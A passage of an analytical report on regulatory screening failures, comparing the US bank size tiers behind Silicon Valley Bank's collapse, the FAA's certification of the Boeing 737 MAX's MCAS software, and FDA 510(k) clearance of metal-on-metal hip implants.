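He also saw a contradiction in the audit. It called the supervision of Northern Rock an extreme case that did not reflect the FSA's general practice, yet the agency was starting a major overhaul. This was a fair reading of the summary in March 2008. Within months, however, Royal Bank of Scotland needed a government rescue, and the FSA had also given that bank lighter supervision.

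### The American size tiers

After the 2008 crisis, the US Congress chose a simpler screen based on size. The Dodd-Frank Act required the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to write and enforce stricter rules for banking groups with assets of $50 billion or more. These rules cover capital (the owners' money, which absorbs losses), liquidity, plans for winding up a failed bank, and stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope with a severe downturn.

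In 2018 the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act raised the general threshold to $250 billion. The Federal Reserve could still apply stricter rules to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion. It did so in 2019, in a rule that sorted large banks into four categories by assets and other indicators, such as foreign business and short-term borrowing in the markets. SVB later entered Category IV, the least strict.

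The Federal Reserve also groups its examiners by bank size, according to the *Executive Summary* (2023) of its review of SVB. One group supervises community banks with less than $10 billion in assets, another supervises regional banks with up to $100 billion, and a third supervises most larger banks. Until July 2018, the threshold for the third group was $50 billion. Raising it delayed closer supervision of SVB by at least three years.

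SVB had about $50 billion in assets at the end of 2017, and examiners had begun to discuss moving it to the large-bank group. After the 2018 law, SVB stayed in the regional group and did not plan for stricter rules. An official told the Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General, for its *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), that supervision of regional banks became more like supervision of small ones, and that a $95 billion bank was treated the same as a $10 billion one.

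| Date | SVB's assets | Position in the tiers |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2017 | about $50 billion | On the edge of the large-bank group |
| End of 2018 | under $100 billion | Regional group, after the threshold doubled |
| End of 2020 | $113 billion | Still in the regional group |
| June 2021 | about $161 billion | Four-quarter average passes $100 billion; enters Category IV |
| July–August 2022 | about $211 billion | First stricter liquidity rules apply; new team reaches full strength |
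| March 2023 | about $212 billion | Fails |
| 2024 | – | First official stress test would have taken place |

A bank entered Category IV only when its average assets over four consecutive quarters reached $100 billion. Averaging prevents one unusual quarter from changing a bank's category, and it causes little delay when growth is slow. A bank growing by 5% a year has less than $102 billion when its average reaches $100 billion, but one that doubles every year has about $127 billion. SVB had about $161 billion at that point. Its rapid growth was itself a danger because its controls did not keep up, and that growth also made the average lag further behind the bank's actual size.

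Transition periods then added to the delay. SVB had until July 2022 to meet the first of the stricter liquidity rules, and its first official stress test was due in 2024. Regulators give banks time to prepare because the new rules are expensive and complicated to follow. But SVB was growing so quickly that the rules it faced at any given time were designed for a much smaller bank.

Examiners could have prepared for SVB's move into Category IV, since its managers were forecasting more growth and planning an acquisition. They did not, partly because senior officials did not want them to "pull forward" large-bank standards before the law required it, according to the Federal Reserve (2023). Staff described a "cliff effect" when the bank crossed the threshold. The San Francisco branch asked for 12 more people in March 2021, but the new team was not complete until August 2022, by which time the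 bank had grown by another $50 billion. One official suggested bringing in large-bank specialists once a growing bank reaches $75 billion. At SVB that would have happened in about 2020, roughly a year before it entered Category IV.

### Fifty hours a year on liquidity

While SVB was in the regional group, a second screen influenced how much time examiners spent on it. The Federal Reserve's Bank Exams Tailored to Risk (BETR) program uses financial data to class each of a bank's activities as low, moderate or high risk, then recommends a number of examination hours for each subject. For SVB in 2019, it recommended 4,870 hours, including 3,920 for credit risk (the risk that borrowers do not repay) and 50 for liquidity. In 2020, as deposits grew rapidly, it again recommended 50 hours for liquidity.

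The Federal Reserve OIG learned that officials had developed BETR for community banks and tested it only against those banks' performance around the 2008 crisis. They never tested it on regional banks, because there were too few. This is a clear case of the "model myopia" that Black and Baldwin describe.

Examiners could depart from the recommended hours and did, spending 7,919 hours on SVB in 2019 and 6,872 in 2020. But staff disagreed about how much freedom they had, and one called the recommended hours "a detrimental handcuff". Scheduled supervision of SVB also dropped by more than 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic, while the bank's assets doubled.

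In 2020 the Federal Reserve paused on-site examinations of regional banks and drew up a list of priorities. Officials classed SVB as low risk because its customers were technology and investment firms, which the pandemic affected less directly than it did hotels and restaurants. Examiners cancelled five planned examinations. The classification was a reasonable judgment of SVB's risk from bad loans, but the pandemic endangered the bank by bringing it too much money too quickly, as investors put large sums into technology companies that then deposited the cash there.

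The cancellations themselves probably did limited harm, because none of the five examinations was about liquidity or interest rates, the two risks that caused SVB to fail. Two concerned the quality of the bank's loans, and the others covered money laundering, international business and non-banking activities.

The standard measure of stable funding, the share of a bank's assets funded by "core" deposits, also misled supervisors. Core deposits exclude large fixed-term deposits and those placed through brokers. SVB looked safe on this measure, but 94% of its deposits were uninsured at the end of 2022, mostly because they exceeded the $250,000 federal insurance limit, so customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

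Many of those customers also knew one another. SVB served nearly half of the venture-backed technology and life-science companies in the United States, and the same investors advised many of them. Depositors who follow the same advice can all withdraw their money at once. In 2019 examiners noted that SVB's funding was concentrated in venture capital and private equity firms, but later that year they described its depositors as generally well diversified. This repeated, within a single bank, the mistake of treating linked risks as separate.

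### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

SVB had put much of its new money into long-term government and mortgage bonds. Bond prices fall when interest rates rise, and the Federal Reserve raised its main rate from 0.25% in March 2022 to 4.5% in December. By the third quarter of 2022, the losses on SVB's bonds exceeded its capital. SVB could leave most of these losses out of its accounts as long as it kept the bonds, but it would have to sell them if depositors wanted their money back.

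On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise capital. The next day customers withdrew more than $40 billion, about a quarter of all deposits, and asked to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. California's regulator closed the bank that day. By comparison, Washington Mutual, an American bank that failed in 2008, had lost $19 billion over 16 days.

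Fear spread quickly to other mid-sized banks. Signature Bank failed within days and First Republic later that spring. SVB had been the 16th largest bank in the country, Signature the 29th and First Republic the 14th, according to Tarullo's *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*. Although none was among the ten largest, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the federal deposit insurer feared a wider panic, so they took emergency measures over the weekend after SVB closed.

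Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, ordered a review of SVB's failure and published it on 28 April 2023. In his covering letter he wrote that contagion from the failure had consequences for the financial system that the size tiers did not account for. The tiers are based on the assumption that the possible harm from a bank's failure depends mostly on its own size and business. But if depositors at many banks react to the same news, the failure of one mid-sized bank can do as much damage as that of a much larger one. The review did not examine this problem further because it covered risks to individual firms and left out the Federal Reserve's work on financial stability.

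### Did the tiers fail, or the supervisors?

The Federal Reserve's review blamed SVB's managers first, but also the 2018 law, how the Federal Reserve had applied it, and a change of culture. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting.

The Federal Reserve (2023) calculated how SVB would have done under the old, stricter rules. The liquidity coverage ratio compares a bank's cash and easily sold assets with the money that might flow out in 30 days of stress, and it should be at least 100%. SVB would have been below 100% at the end of every month from March 2022 to February 2023, and in February it would have been about $14 billion short. It would have passed every time under a reduced version of the requirement that could apply to some Category IV banks.

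This is good evidence that the stricter rule would have flagged SVB a year before it failed, but weaker evidence that the rule would have saved the bank. Another $14 billion would have covered less than half of the first day's withdrawals. The review suggests that SVB might have changed its behaviour earlier if it had needed to publish a failing ratio, but acknowledges that it might also have reduced its foreign business to stay out of the stricter category.

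The OIG's report, published in September 2023, blamed the examiners more. The law firm Davis Polk, which advises large banks, read the OIG as blaming the tiers only for the period when SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets, and as not blaming a less assertive culture at all. The firm therefore concluded that applying stricter rules to every bank above $100 billion would be a serious mistake, because the rules would not prevent failures like SVB's and their cost would push mid-sized banks to grow or merge.

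There is a lot of evidence that supervisors could have acted without new rules. In March 2019 examiners told SVB to improve its liquidity management but gave it the best possible liquidity rating because it had plenty of cash. They kept that rating until August 2022. When SVB failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Six were about liquidity, one was about interest rates, and at least a dozen were about computer systems and data security. Jeremy Newell of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents the largest American banks, told the House Oversight Committee (2023) that examiners needed to direct their attention better, and that tougher supervision or more rules would not be enough. His employer had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the findings give it some support.

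The Federal Reserve also had a screen that worked. In June 2022, nine months before SVB failed, a surveillance team that compared banks with one another warned that rising rates had caused large losses on bonds at many of them. It named SVB's parent company as one of the worst affected and put it on a watch list. The examiners did not change their plans, and two months after the warning they wrote that SVB's large holdings of cash and government-backed bonds reduced its risks.

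Even so, the tiers contributed to these mistakes. Because SVB spent so long in the regional group, examiners used to smaller banks gave it satisfactory ratings, and the large-bank team inherited those ratings. By late 2021 that team had found serious weaknesses and considered a downgrade. Officials waited because the previous team had rated the bank satisfactory only a few months before, and the downgrade came in August 2022. Examiners spent more than three times as many hours on SVB in 2022 as in 2019, so by then a lack of attention was no longer the main problem.

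The Federal Reserve OIG found that regional examiners relied too much on SVB's good financial results and too little on the quality of its risk management. It found that the large-bank examiners concentrated on risk management and paid too little attention to the growing losses on SVB's bonds. Moving a bank to a stricter tier therefore changed the focus of supervision as well as its intensity.

Davis Polk is probably right that better examiners could have caught SVB's problems under the existing rules, but the tiers may still have contributed, because they determined which examiners SVB had until 2021 and how much experience those examiners had with large banks. A single failure is not enough to determine how much each cause mattered. Davis Polk also described Barr's review as essentially a self-assessment by supervisory staff, produced under extreme time pressure. The Federal Reserve's *Preface*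 (2023) confirms that the review took less than seven weeks, but states that the staff who did it had not directly supervised SVB.

### American bank supervision in 2025 and 2026

The Federal Reserve accepted the OIG's recommendations. It promised to revise its supervision of regional banks by the end of 2024 and said it might stop using BETR for some or all of them. The larger change since then has been a move towards lighter supervision under officials President Trump appointed. Tarullo cites news reports from 2025 that the Federal Reserve would cut its supervision staff by 30% and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, was also losing staff.

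In November 2025 the Federal Reserve published principles telling examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on procedures and paperwork. The principles address one criticism of the SVB examiners, that they had devoted many findings to computer systems. The Federal Reserve also relaxed its ratings for large banking groups that month. A group with one "deficient" rating can now count as well managed if its other two ratings are satisfactory. SVB's parent company had that combination in August 2022, with a deficient rating for governance and satisfactory ones for capital and liquidity. Under the old test, the deficient rating helped trigger restrictions on its business.

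Daniel Tarullo, who led the Federal Reserve's work on bank regulation until 2017 and helped write many of the rules it later loosened, expects lighter supervision to fail. But he points out that the problems at SVB, Signature and First Republic lasted for years under both Republican and Democratic appointees. He thinks supervision is likely to fail sometimes even when the people in charge want it to be strong. Senior officials cannot easily check whether an examiner has judged a bank well, so they standardise the work, which can discourage the independent judgement examiners are there to provide. BETR's recommended hours seem to have had this effect at SVB. With 30% fewer staff, the Federal Reserve will probably have to rely more on such tools to decide which banks to examine closely.

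## The flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX

During the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017, Boeing presented a piece of flight-control software to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, as a modest addition to an existing system. Boeing then made the software much more powerful, so it outgrew its original description much as Silicon Valley Bank outgrew the tier in which its supervisors had placed it. The FAA did not examine the software in detail until after a MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018. Another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, and 346 people died in the two accidents.

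### What the software did

In 2011 Boeing chose to fit larger, more efficient engines to the 737, a 1967 design, because it thought it had no time to develop a new aircraft to compete with Airbus. The 737 sits low to the ground, so the new engines had to go further forward and higher up. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), this changed how the plane handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. With the nose already high, engine thrust tended to push it higher and could cause a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In a tight, high-speed turn that the FAA requires as a test, pilots also felt the control column slacken, although the force needed to move it should have changed smoothly.

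Boeing's remedy was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor near the nose showed a high angle of attack, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that MCAS acted only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

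The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On both flights that crashed, the sensor in use gave a false high reading. On the Lion Air flight in Indonesia, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few movements. All 189 people on board died. The Ethiopian Airlines crew apparently switched off the stabiliser's electric motor, but by then the plane was tilting nose-down and they had to keep pulling on the column. They seem to have switched the motor back on shortly before the crash, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. All 157 people on board died.

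### How the FAA chose what to examine

The FAA treated the MAX as an amended version of the previous 737. Under its Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer must show that the changed parts of a design, and any parts they affect, meet the relevant standards, but the rest need not be reassessed. The rule clears a product partly by its likeness to an earlier one, which is reasonable for an aircraft with decades of service. The FAA asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from NASA, nine foreign aviation authorities and the FAA itself, to review the certification. The team's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the rule. The rule worked well for separate changes but did not adequately cover how they interacted with one another and with the crew.

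Boeing's application listed twelve significant changes, including the engines, electronically controlled spoilers (panels on the wings that reduce lift) and stronger landing gear. It included MCAS under "system revisions" rather than listing it separately. The FAA concentrated on the engines, spoilers and landing gear.

The agency also had to decide which work to do itself. It lets some Boeing employees, called authorised representatives, check designs against the rules on its behalf, so that its own engineers can focus on what is new or critical. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the MAX's 91 certification plans. The Joint Authorities Technical Review did not consider delegation unsafe in itself, since most aviation regulators delegate. But it concluded that the FAA office overseeing Boeing may have had too few specialists on the project, and that some of the office's engineers had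 little experience of key technical aspects.

The reviewers could not work out how the FAA office chose which items its staff would see. Other authorities publish their criteria, which are usually how critical and how novel an item is and what past experience suggests. The reviewers thought MCAS should have counted as novel. Boeing had put an earlier version on an Air Force refuelling tanker, but that version used at least two sensors and moved the stabiliser only once per activation. The tanker's pilots could also switch it off by pulling back on the column.

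### An addition to "Speed Trim"

Whether FAA engineers saw MCAS as new depended largely on how Boeing described it. The 737 already had a speed trim system that moved the stabiliser automatically. In 2013 Boeing employees discussed the risk that emphasising MCAS as a new function would bring "greater certification and training impact". They planned to keep using the name MCAS internally but describe it to outsiders as an addition to speed trim. An authorised representative, whose job was to act for the FAA, agreed to the plan.

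Boeing disputes the implication, and told the House committee in 2020 that its employees had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA by name and called it new. The committee accepts that Boeing did not hide the system's existence and that MCAS was technically part of speed trim. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report after two crashes and selected these emails from an estimated 600,000 pages of records, which may make the plan look more important than it was. But the Transportation Department's inspector general reached a similar conclusion about the effect. Because Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification that would act only in limited conditions, the FAA did not make it an area of emphasis or review it in more detail.

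### The redesign of March 2016

The description of limited conditions was accurate at first. The original MCAS acted only at high speeds, and only when both the angle of attack and the G-force (the extra load people on board feel in a tight turn) were high. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. Then test pilots found that the MAX also handled badly when close to stalling at lower speeds. On 30 March 2016 Boeing's managers approved a version that could act at those speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees.

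The NTSB's account of the MCAS version that Boeing delivered includes no G-force condition. Without one, a faulty angle-of-attack sensor could activate MCAS soon after an ordinary take-off. The original version would probably have stayed inactive, because it required a high G-force, which a normal climb does not produce.

The redesign also made the pilots' reaction time more important. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, and Boeing assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within four seconds, by which time the stabiliser would have moved about 1.1 degrees. At that rate, the original version would have reached its limit in just over two seconds, so a slower response could not have increased that movement. The new version could keep moving the stabiliser for about nine seconds. The first activations on the two flights that crashed lasted ten and nine seconds.

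While Boeing was making MCAS more powerful, the FAA was giving up its own part in approving the safety documents that covered it.

| Date | MCAS | The FAA's part |
|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | Up to 0.6 degrees, at high speeds only | Keeps the stabiliser safety analysis for its own approval |
| March 2016 | Up to 2.5 degrees, at low speeds too | Agrees to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual |
| December 2016 | No further change | Accepts the stabiliser analysis and delegates its approval to Boeing |
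| January 2017 | No further change | Rejects the autopilot system's safety analysis, asks for corrections and delegates approval of the corrected version |
| March 2017 | No further change | Certifies the MAX |

Boeing asked to remove MCAS from the manual about three hours after its managers approved the system's redesign. Its chief technical pilot for the 737 told an FAA official that MCAS operated only far outside normal flying conditions. The official agreed to the removal without knowing about the redesign, and the House committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about it.

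The table also shows that the FAA rightly reserved the two safety analyses most relevant to MCAS for itself, but it handed them over to Boeing near the end of the project. This suggests that it did not simply overlook the system. Keeping the analyses might still not have been enough, because the Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the documents Boeing submitted would not have shown FAA engineers which signals MCAS relied on or how far it could move the stabiliser.

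### A rating based on expected conditions

Aircraft engineers rate each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. A worse rating means that the failure must be rarer, and it can require backups such as a second sensor. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS "major" in normal flight and "hazardous" in a less usual range of flying conditions. A hazardous failure must have a probability of no more than 1 in 10 million. Boeing's calculation included a 1 in 1,000 chance that the plane would be in the unusual range at all:

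1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000

The system could therefore fail 1 time in 10,000 and still meet the target, a thousand times the rate that would have been allowed if Boeing had left the flying conditions out of the calculation. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the 1 in 1,000 figure came from guidance for choosing test flights and that using it this way was not standard practice.

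Even if the figure was right, the multiplication covers only harm that occurs in unusual conditions. A broken sensor can give a false reading at any time, and MCAS activated shortly after take-off on both flights that crashed. Safety then depended on pilots quickly recognising the problem, as the "major" rating for normal flight assumed they would. Boeing expected them to treat it as a runaway stabiliser, a fault they already had a procedure for.

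The NTSB found that Boeing had tested this assumption in a simulator by moving the stabiliser, without simulating the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. A real sensor fault also made the captain's control column shake and set off warnings that the speed and altitude readings disagreed, so pilots had to work out which problem to deal with first. A different Lion Air crew had met the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight and landed safely, but the NTSB found that even this crew had not responded as Boeing had assumed.

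The four-second assumption also had a weak basis. It came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know what is about to go wrong. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies supporting the guidance and cited a NASA experiment in which airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

In a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result "catastrophic". Another pilot took about four seconds. Two pilots are far too few to estimate how often crews would be slow, but one slow response was a good reason to test more pilots. At the time, an engineer asked colleagues whether they should use the catastrophic rating, on the assumption that some pilots would not recognise the problem quickly enough.

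### The missing reclassification

The NTSB notes that Boeing's pilots re-evaluated the hazards of the redesigned MCAS in a simulator after March 2016 and that the company kept the same classification. Investigators have often described the system as if nobody had rated it again, which is therefore only partly true. The evaluation seems to have carried over the old assumptions, since none of the simulator tests that the NTSB describes included a faulty sensor.

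Boeing had further chances to reconsider. The authorised representative who had asked about the failure of a single sensor in December 2015 raised concerns again in June 2016, after MCAS repeatedly counteracted a test pilot's adjustments. Another engineer asked whether this was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, but added that a pilot could fight MCAS and end up with the stabiliser badly out of position. At a meeting that month, Boeing decided that a faulty sensor did not require a redesign. It also judged repeated activations to be no worse than one. After the Lion Air crash, investigators found in a simulator that if the pilot did not respond to two activations, the control column became too heavy to move.

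The FAA made no new assessment of its own. Boeing did not update the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to cover MCAS at low speeds, so the documents that FAA engineers used still described the weaker system. No rule required the FAA to reconsider its earlier view of MCAS, whereas a rule did eventually require SVB's move to a stricter tier, though late.

### Was the screen at fault, or the disclosure?

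Boeing submitted no certification documents to the FAA on the changes to MCAS, including its much greater power to lower the nose, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020). Courthouse News (2020), reporting on the same investigation, adds that FAA flight-test staff learned of the changes, but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft did not. Boeing says that it told the FAA about the low-speed version many times and that FAA staff saw it operate during test flights. These accounts are compatible, because the information reached the agency in fragments that nobody there put together.

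The slow simulator response is a clearer case of withheld evidence. Boeing recorded it in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorised representatives worked on those documents or received copies. The House committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA. No specific rule required them to, a serious weakness in a system that relied on these employees to act for the FAA.

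The FAA's response to the first crash suggests that disclosure was only part of the problem. An emergency directive in November 2018 reminded pilots how to deal with a runaway stabiliser but did not mention MCAS. The agency then reviewed how it had certified the system, and a draft of that review dated 8 February 2019 noted gaps in the information Boeing had provided but identified no "noncompliances". The Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed a month later, and the FAA grounded the MAX three days after that. If the draft was right, Boeing could have followed every rule and still left the FAA's engineers uninformed.

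The committee's Republican leaders also emphasised the process. In a statement published by AJOT as *Ranking Members Graves Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737*, they argued that the FAA had followed its procedures and had based its decisions on assumptions that it and Boeing now had to re-evaluate.

Boeing's poor disclosure probably explains why FAA engineers misjudged MCAS, but the FAA's screening method made the misjudgement likely and hard to correct. The agency looked for novelty and relied on the applicant to point it out. Calling a system new could mean delays and extra expense for Boeing, so the company had a reason to make it sound familiar. A regulator can punish a manufacturer that hides something, but it also needs a way to notice changes that the manufacturer has not emphasised.

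Better information would probably have helped. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA engineers who fully understood MCAS would have required an issue paper, a document for settling how an unusual feature can meet the rules. None of the MAX's 88 issue papers was specifically about MCAS. The reviewers thought that such a paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the part of the tail that pilots use to raise the nose. They knew about the crashes when they made this judgement, so it may be somewhat optimistic.

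Close attention from the FAA would not have guaranteed a safer design. FAA specialists examined the MAX's rudder cable, which could be cut by fragments from an exploding engine. At least 18 FAA officials, including 13 technical experts, recommended against accepting the design, but the agency's management approved it.

### The 2021 findings and the new law

The Department of Transportation OIG (2021) agreed that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. It blamed limitations in the FAA's guidance and procedures for a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS. The guidance did not adequately explain how to assess new technology in an old type of aircraft, and the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The inspector general also found that Boeing's authorised representatives were not independent enough, and that FAA engineers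 struggled to do their own certification work while overseeing Boeing's.

The FAA had delegated most of the work but still had not adopted a risk-based approach to overseeing the representatives, so it had no systematic way to decide which parts to check. The inspector general wrote that "much work remains" (quoted in Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight*). The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations, but the inspector general's online record lists two as open, including an update of the Changed Product Rule to deal with technological advances.

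Congress had already changed the law in December 2020 by passing the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The Act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can alter an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew. They must also report later design changes that would materially alter their submissions. These duties address both the vague description of MCAS and the redesign that the FAA's certification engineers never heard about, but the Act still depends on manufacturers to report honestly.

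The Act also allows larger fines for companies that put undue pressure on employees acting for the FAA, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Boeing had agreed to pay $1.21 million, a very small sum for a company of its size, to settle allegations that included such pressure.

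## Metal-on-metal hip implants and clearance by similarity

The Boeing 737 MAX was certified partly because it resembled the previous 737. Makers of medical devices in the United States can go further, because the older device they use for comparison may itself have been cleared for its similarity to an even older one. In the 2000s this allowed companies to sell metal-on-metal hip implants, in which a metal ball moves in a metal socket, without first testing them in patients. Medical Xpress (2012) reported estimates that more than 500,000 Americans had received one, mostly between 2003 and 2010. The Johnson & Johnson subsidiary DePuy recalled one model, the ASR XL, worldwide in 2010 because it failed so often.

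### Device classes and the 510(k) route

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts the medical devices it regulates into three classes by risk. *Medical Devices* (2009), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the GAO, gives reading glasses as an example of class I, powered bone drills of class II, and pacemakers of class III. Most class I devices need no review before sale.

A class III device normally needs premarket approval. The manufacturer must provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, usually with data from patients. A class II device normally takes an easier route, named after section 510(k) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer has to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, meaning a device that is already legally on sale and does not need premarket approval. FDA reviewers work through up to four questions:

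1. Does the new device have the same intended use as the predicate? If not, the FDA refuses clearance.
2. Does it have the same technological characteristics? If so, reviewers go straight to question 4.
3. Do the new characteristics raise new types of questions about safety or effectiveness? If so, the FDA refuses clearance.
4. Do the description or the test results show that the two devices are equivalent? If so, the FDA clears the new one for sale.

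Most 510(k) applications need no clinical data. The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, to review the process. In *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), the Institute concluded that, with some exceptions, the 510(k) process is not intended to evaluate safety and effectiveness. Clearance means only that a device is as safe and effective as its predicate, and in most cases nobody had formally assessed the predicate either. The panels that sorted older devices into classes after 1976 had looked at types of device, not individual products.

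### Why some class III devices could use it

Congress created the three classes in 1976, when many high-risk devices were already on sale. It let those types of device, and new devices equivalent to them, use the 510(k) route until the FDA either moved the type to a lower class or began to require premarket approval for it. In 1990 Congress told the FDA to set a schedule for finishing this work. The FDA was still far from finished in fiscal years 2003 to 2007, when it cleared 228 class III applications covering 24 types of device.

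In August 2001 an advisory panel recommended keeping metal-on-metal hips in class III, the high-risk class, because there was too little information to write adequate safety rules for a lower class, according to the FDA's *Effective Date of Requirement for Premarket Approval* (2016). The FDA kept them there but did not require premarket approval for another 15 years, so classifying the hips correctly did not change how the agency reviewed them.

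### The ancestry of the ASR XL

A total hip replacement consists of a cup fixed in the pelvis and a ball, called the head, on a stem in the thigh bone. The standard design has a metal head and a plastic cup. Manufacturers returned to all-metal designs hoping the implants would wear more slowly in younger, more active patients.

In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the ASR XL's predicates, their predicates, and so on, and found 95 devices going back more than five decades. The chain ended with three metal-on-metal hips from before 1976, the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. Manufacturers had long since discontinued all three because patients who received them were much more likely to need a revision, an operation to replace a failed implant. According to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing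 Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), Jeffrey Shuren, then head of the FDA's device centre, said that the law obliged the agency to accept an eligible predicate unless the FDA or a court had ordered it off the market. If a company had withdrawn a device voluntarily, others could still cite it.

The last few links in the chain show how the design grew.

| Device | FDA clearance | Head diameter | Main change |
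|---|---|---|---|
| Wright Metal Transcend, early version | Before 2005 | 28, 32 or 36 mm | – |
| DePuy ASR | August 2005 | 39–55 mm | One-piece metal cup, larger heads |
| DePuy ASR 300 | January 2008 | No change | Three spikes on the cup |
| DePuy ASR XL | July 2008 | 57–63 mm | Larger cups and heads |

According to Ardaugh and colleagues, the FDA cleared the ASR XL in July 2008. DePuy's application, reproduced in Innolitics' *DEPUY ASR XL MODULAR ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM*, described the product as a "line extension" that added sizes. In its three-page summary, DePuy named seven predicates, reported no clinical data and stated that the device raised no new issues of safety or effectiveness. The FDA's review took less than three months.

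The FDA's 2005 decision probably mattered more than its 2008 clearance. DePuy Orthopaedics' *510(k) Summary* (2005) describes the same basic design in the sizes most patients would need. The 2008 clearance covered only the largest sizes, and the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall DEPUY ASR XL ACETABULAR CUP SYSTEM* (2011) lists just 46 units on the market for one of the new cups. The 2005 review took 17 months, according to the FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* record, so it was not rushed. But DePuy's case also rested on similarities in design, material and intended use.

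Other companies supplied even less. Biomet obtained clearance for a metal-on-metal hip in December 2004 with a summary that reads "None provided" under both laboratory and clinical testing (FDA, 2004).

Ardaugh and colleagues also found that the ASR XL combined three features that no earlier device had used together: a porous surface for bone to grow into, a metal-on-metal joint and very large heads. DePuy could cite a predicate for each feature separately, but comparing features one at a time cannot show how they will work together, a weakness that reviewers also found in the FAA's rule for changed aircraft. This criticism fits the 2005 clearance better, because by 2008 DePuy could cite its own ASR, which already had all three features.

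### How small differences add up

Between the early Transcend and the largest ASR XL, the diameter of the head increased from 28 mm to 63 mm. The largest size in one application was often close to the smallest in the next. For example, one application ended at 36 mm and the next began at 39 mm, and a later one ended at 55 mm and the next began at 57 mm. DePuy never had to compare the 63 mm head with the 28 mm head, although a point on the larger head's surface slides 2.25 times as far with each step and its surface area is about five times as large.

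After the recalls, manufacturers examined more than 2,000 failed metal-on-metal hips for the FDA. The FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* lists larger heads, and cups that covered less of the head, among the features associated with more wear. The failed parts had also worn more than the laboratory tests submitted for clearance had predicted. The manufacturers examined only failed hips, so the results cannot show how much a larger head raises the risk of failure.

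A simple calculation shows why nobody need notice such a drift. Suppose 3% of patients with the original hip need a revision within five years, and each new model has a rate one-tenth higher than the model before it. The second model's rate is 3.3%. GAO pointed out that in 2008 a company could compare a new device with the 20th iteration of a type sold before 1976. After 20 such steps the rate would be

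3% × 1.1²⁰ ≈ 20%

A trial comparing the first two models would need about 53,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, and no company would run a trial that large. A trial comparing the newest model with the original would need only about 50 patients in each group. Regulators could therefore detect the drift with a small trial if they kept one well-tested device as a fixed standard, but the 510(k) route lets the standard change with each clearance.

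The calculation assumes that every change makes the hip worse. Many real changes are improvements, so most product lines should worsen more slowly than calculated or get better. But the clearance route does little to ensure this, because a manufacturer does not have to show that its latest hip is as good as the first in the line.

### What the patient registries found

The first clear warnings came from countries with national registries, which record hip replacements and later revisions. *Framing the failure of medical implants* dates the first Australian report of high revision rates for the ASR to 2007. The Australian registry reported a high revision rate for the ASR XL in September 2008, two months after the FDA had cleared the larger sizes. DePuy withdrew the product in Australia in 2009, citing "declining demand".

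In 2010 the registry for England and Wales reported that about 13% of ASR XL patients had needed a revision, another major operation to replace the failed hip, within five years. That was more than four times the rate for all hip replacements combined. DePuy began the worldwide recall that August, and the FDA recorded the cause as "Device Design". The two metal surfaces shed cobalt and chromium particles, which could inflame and damage the tissue around the joint. Failures continued after the recall. *The 10-year outcomes of the ASR XL Acetabular System* (Jin, Ran and colleagues, 2019) followed 74 patients at a Chinese hospital for an average of just over seven years, and 18 of them (24%) needed a revision.

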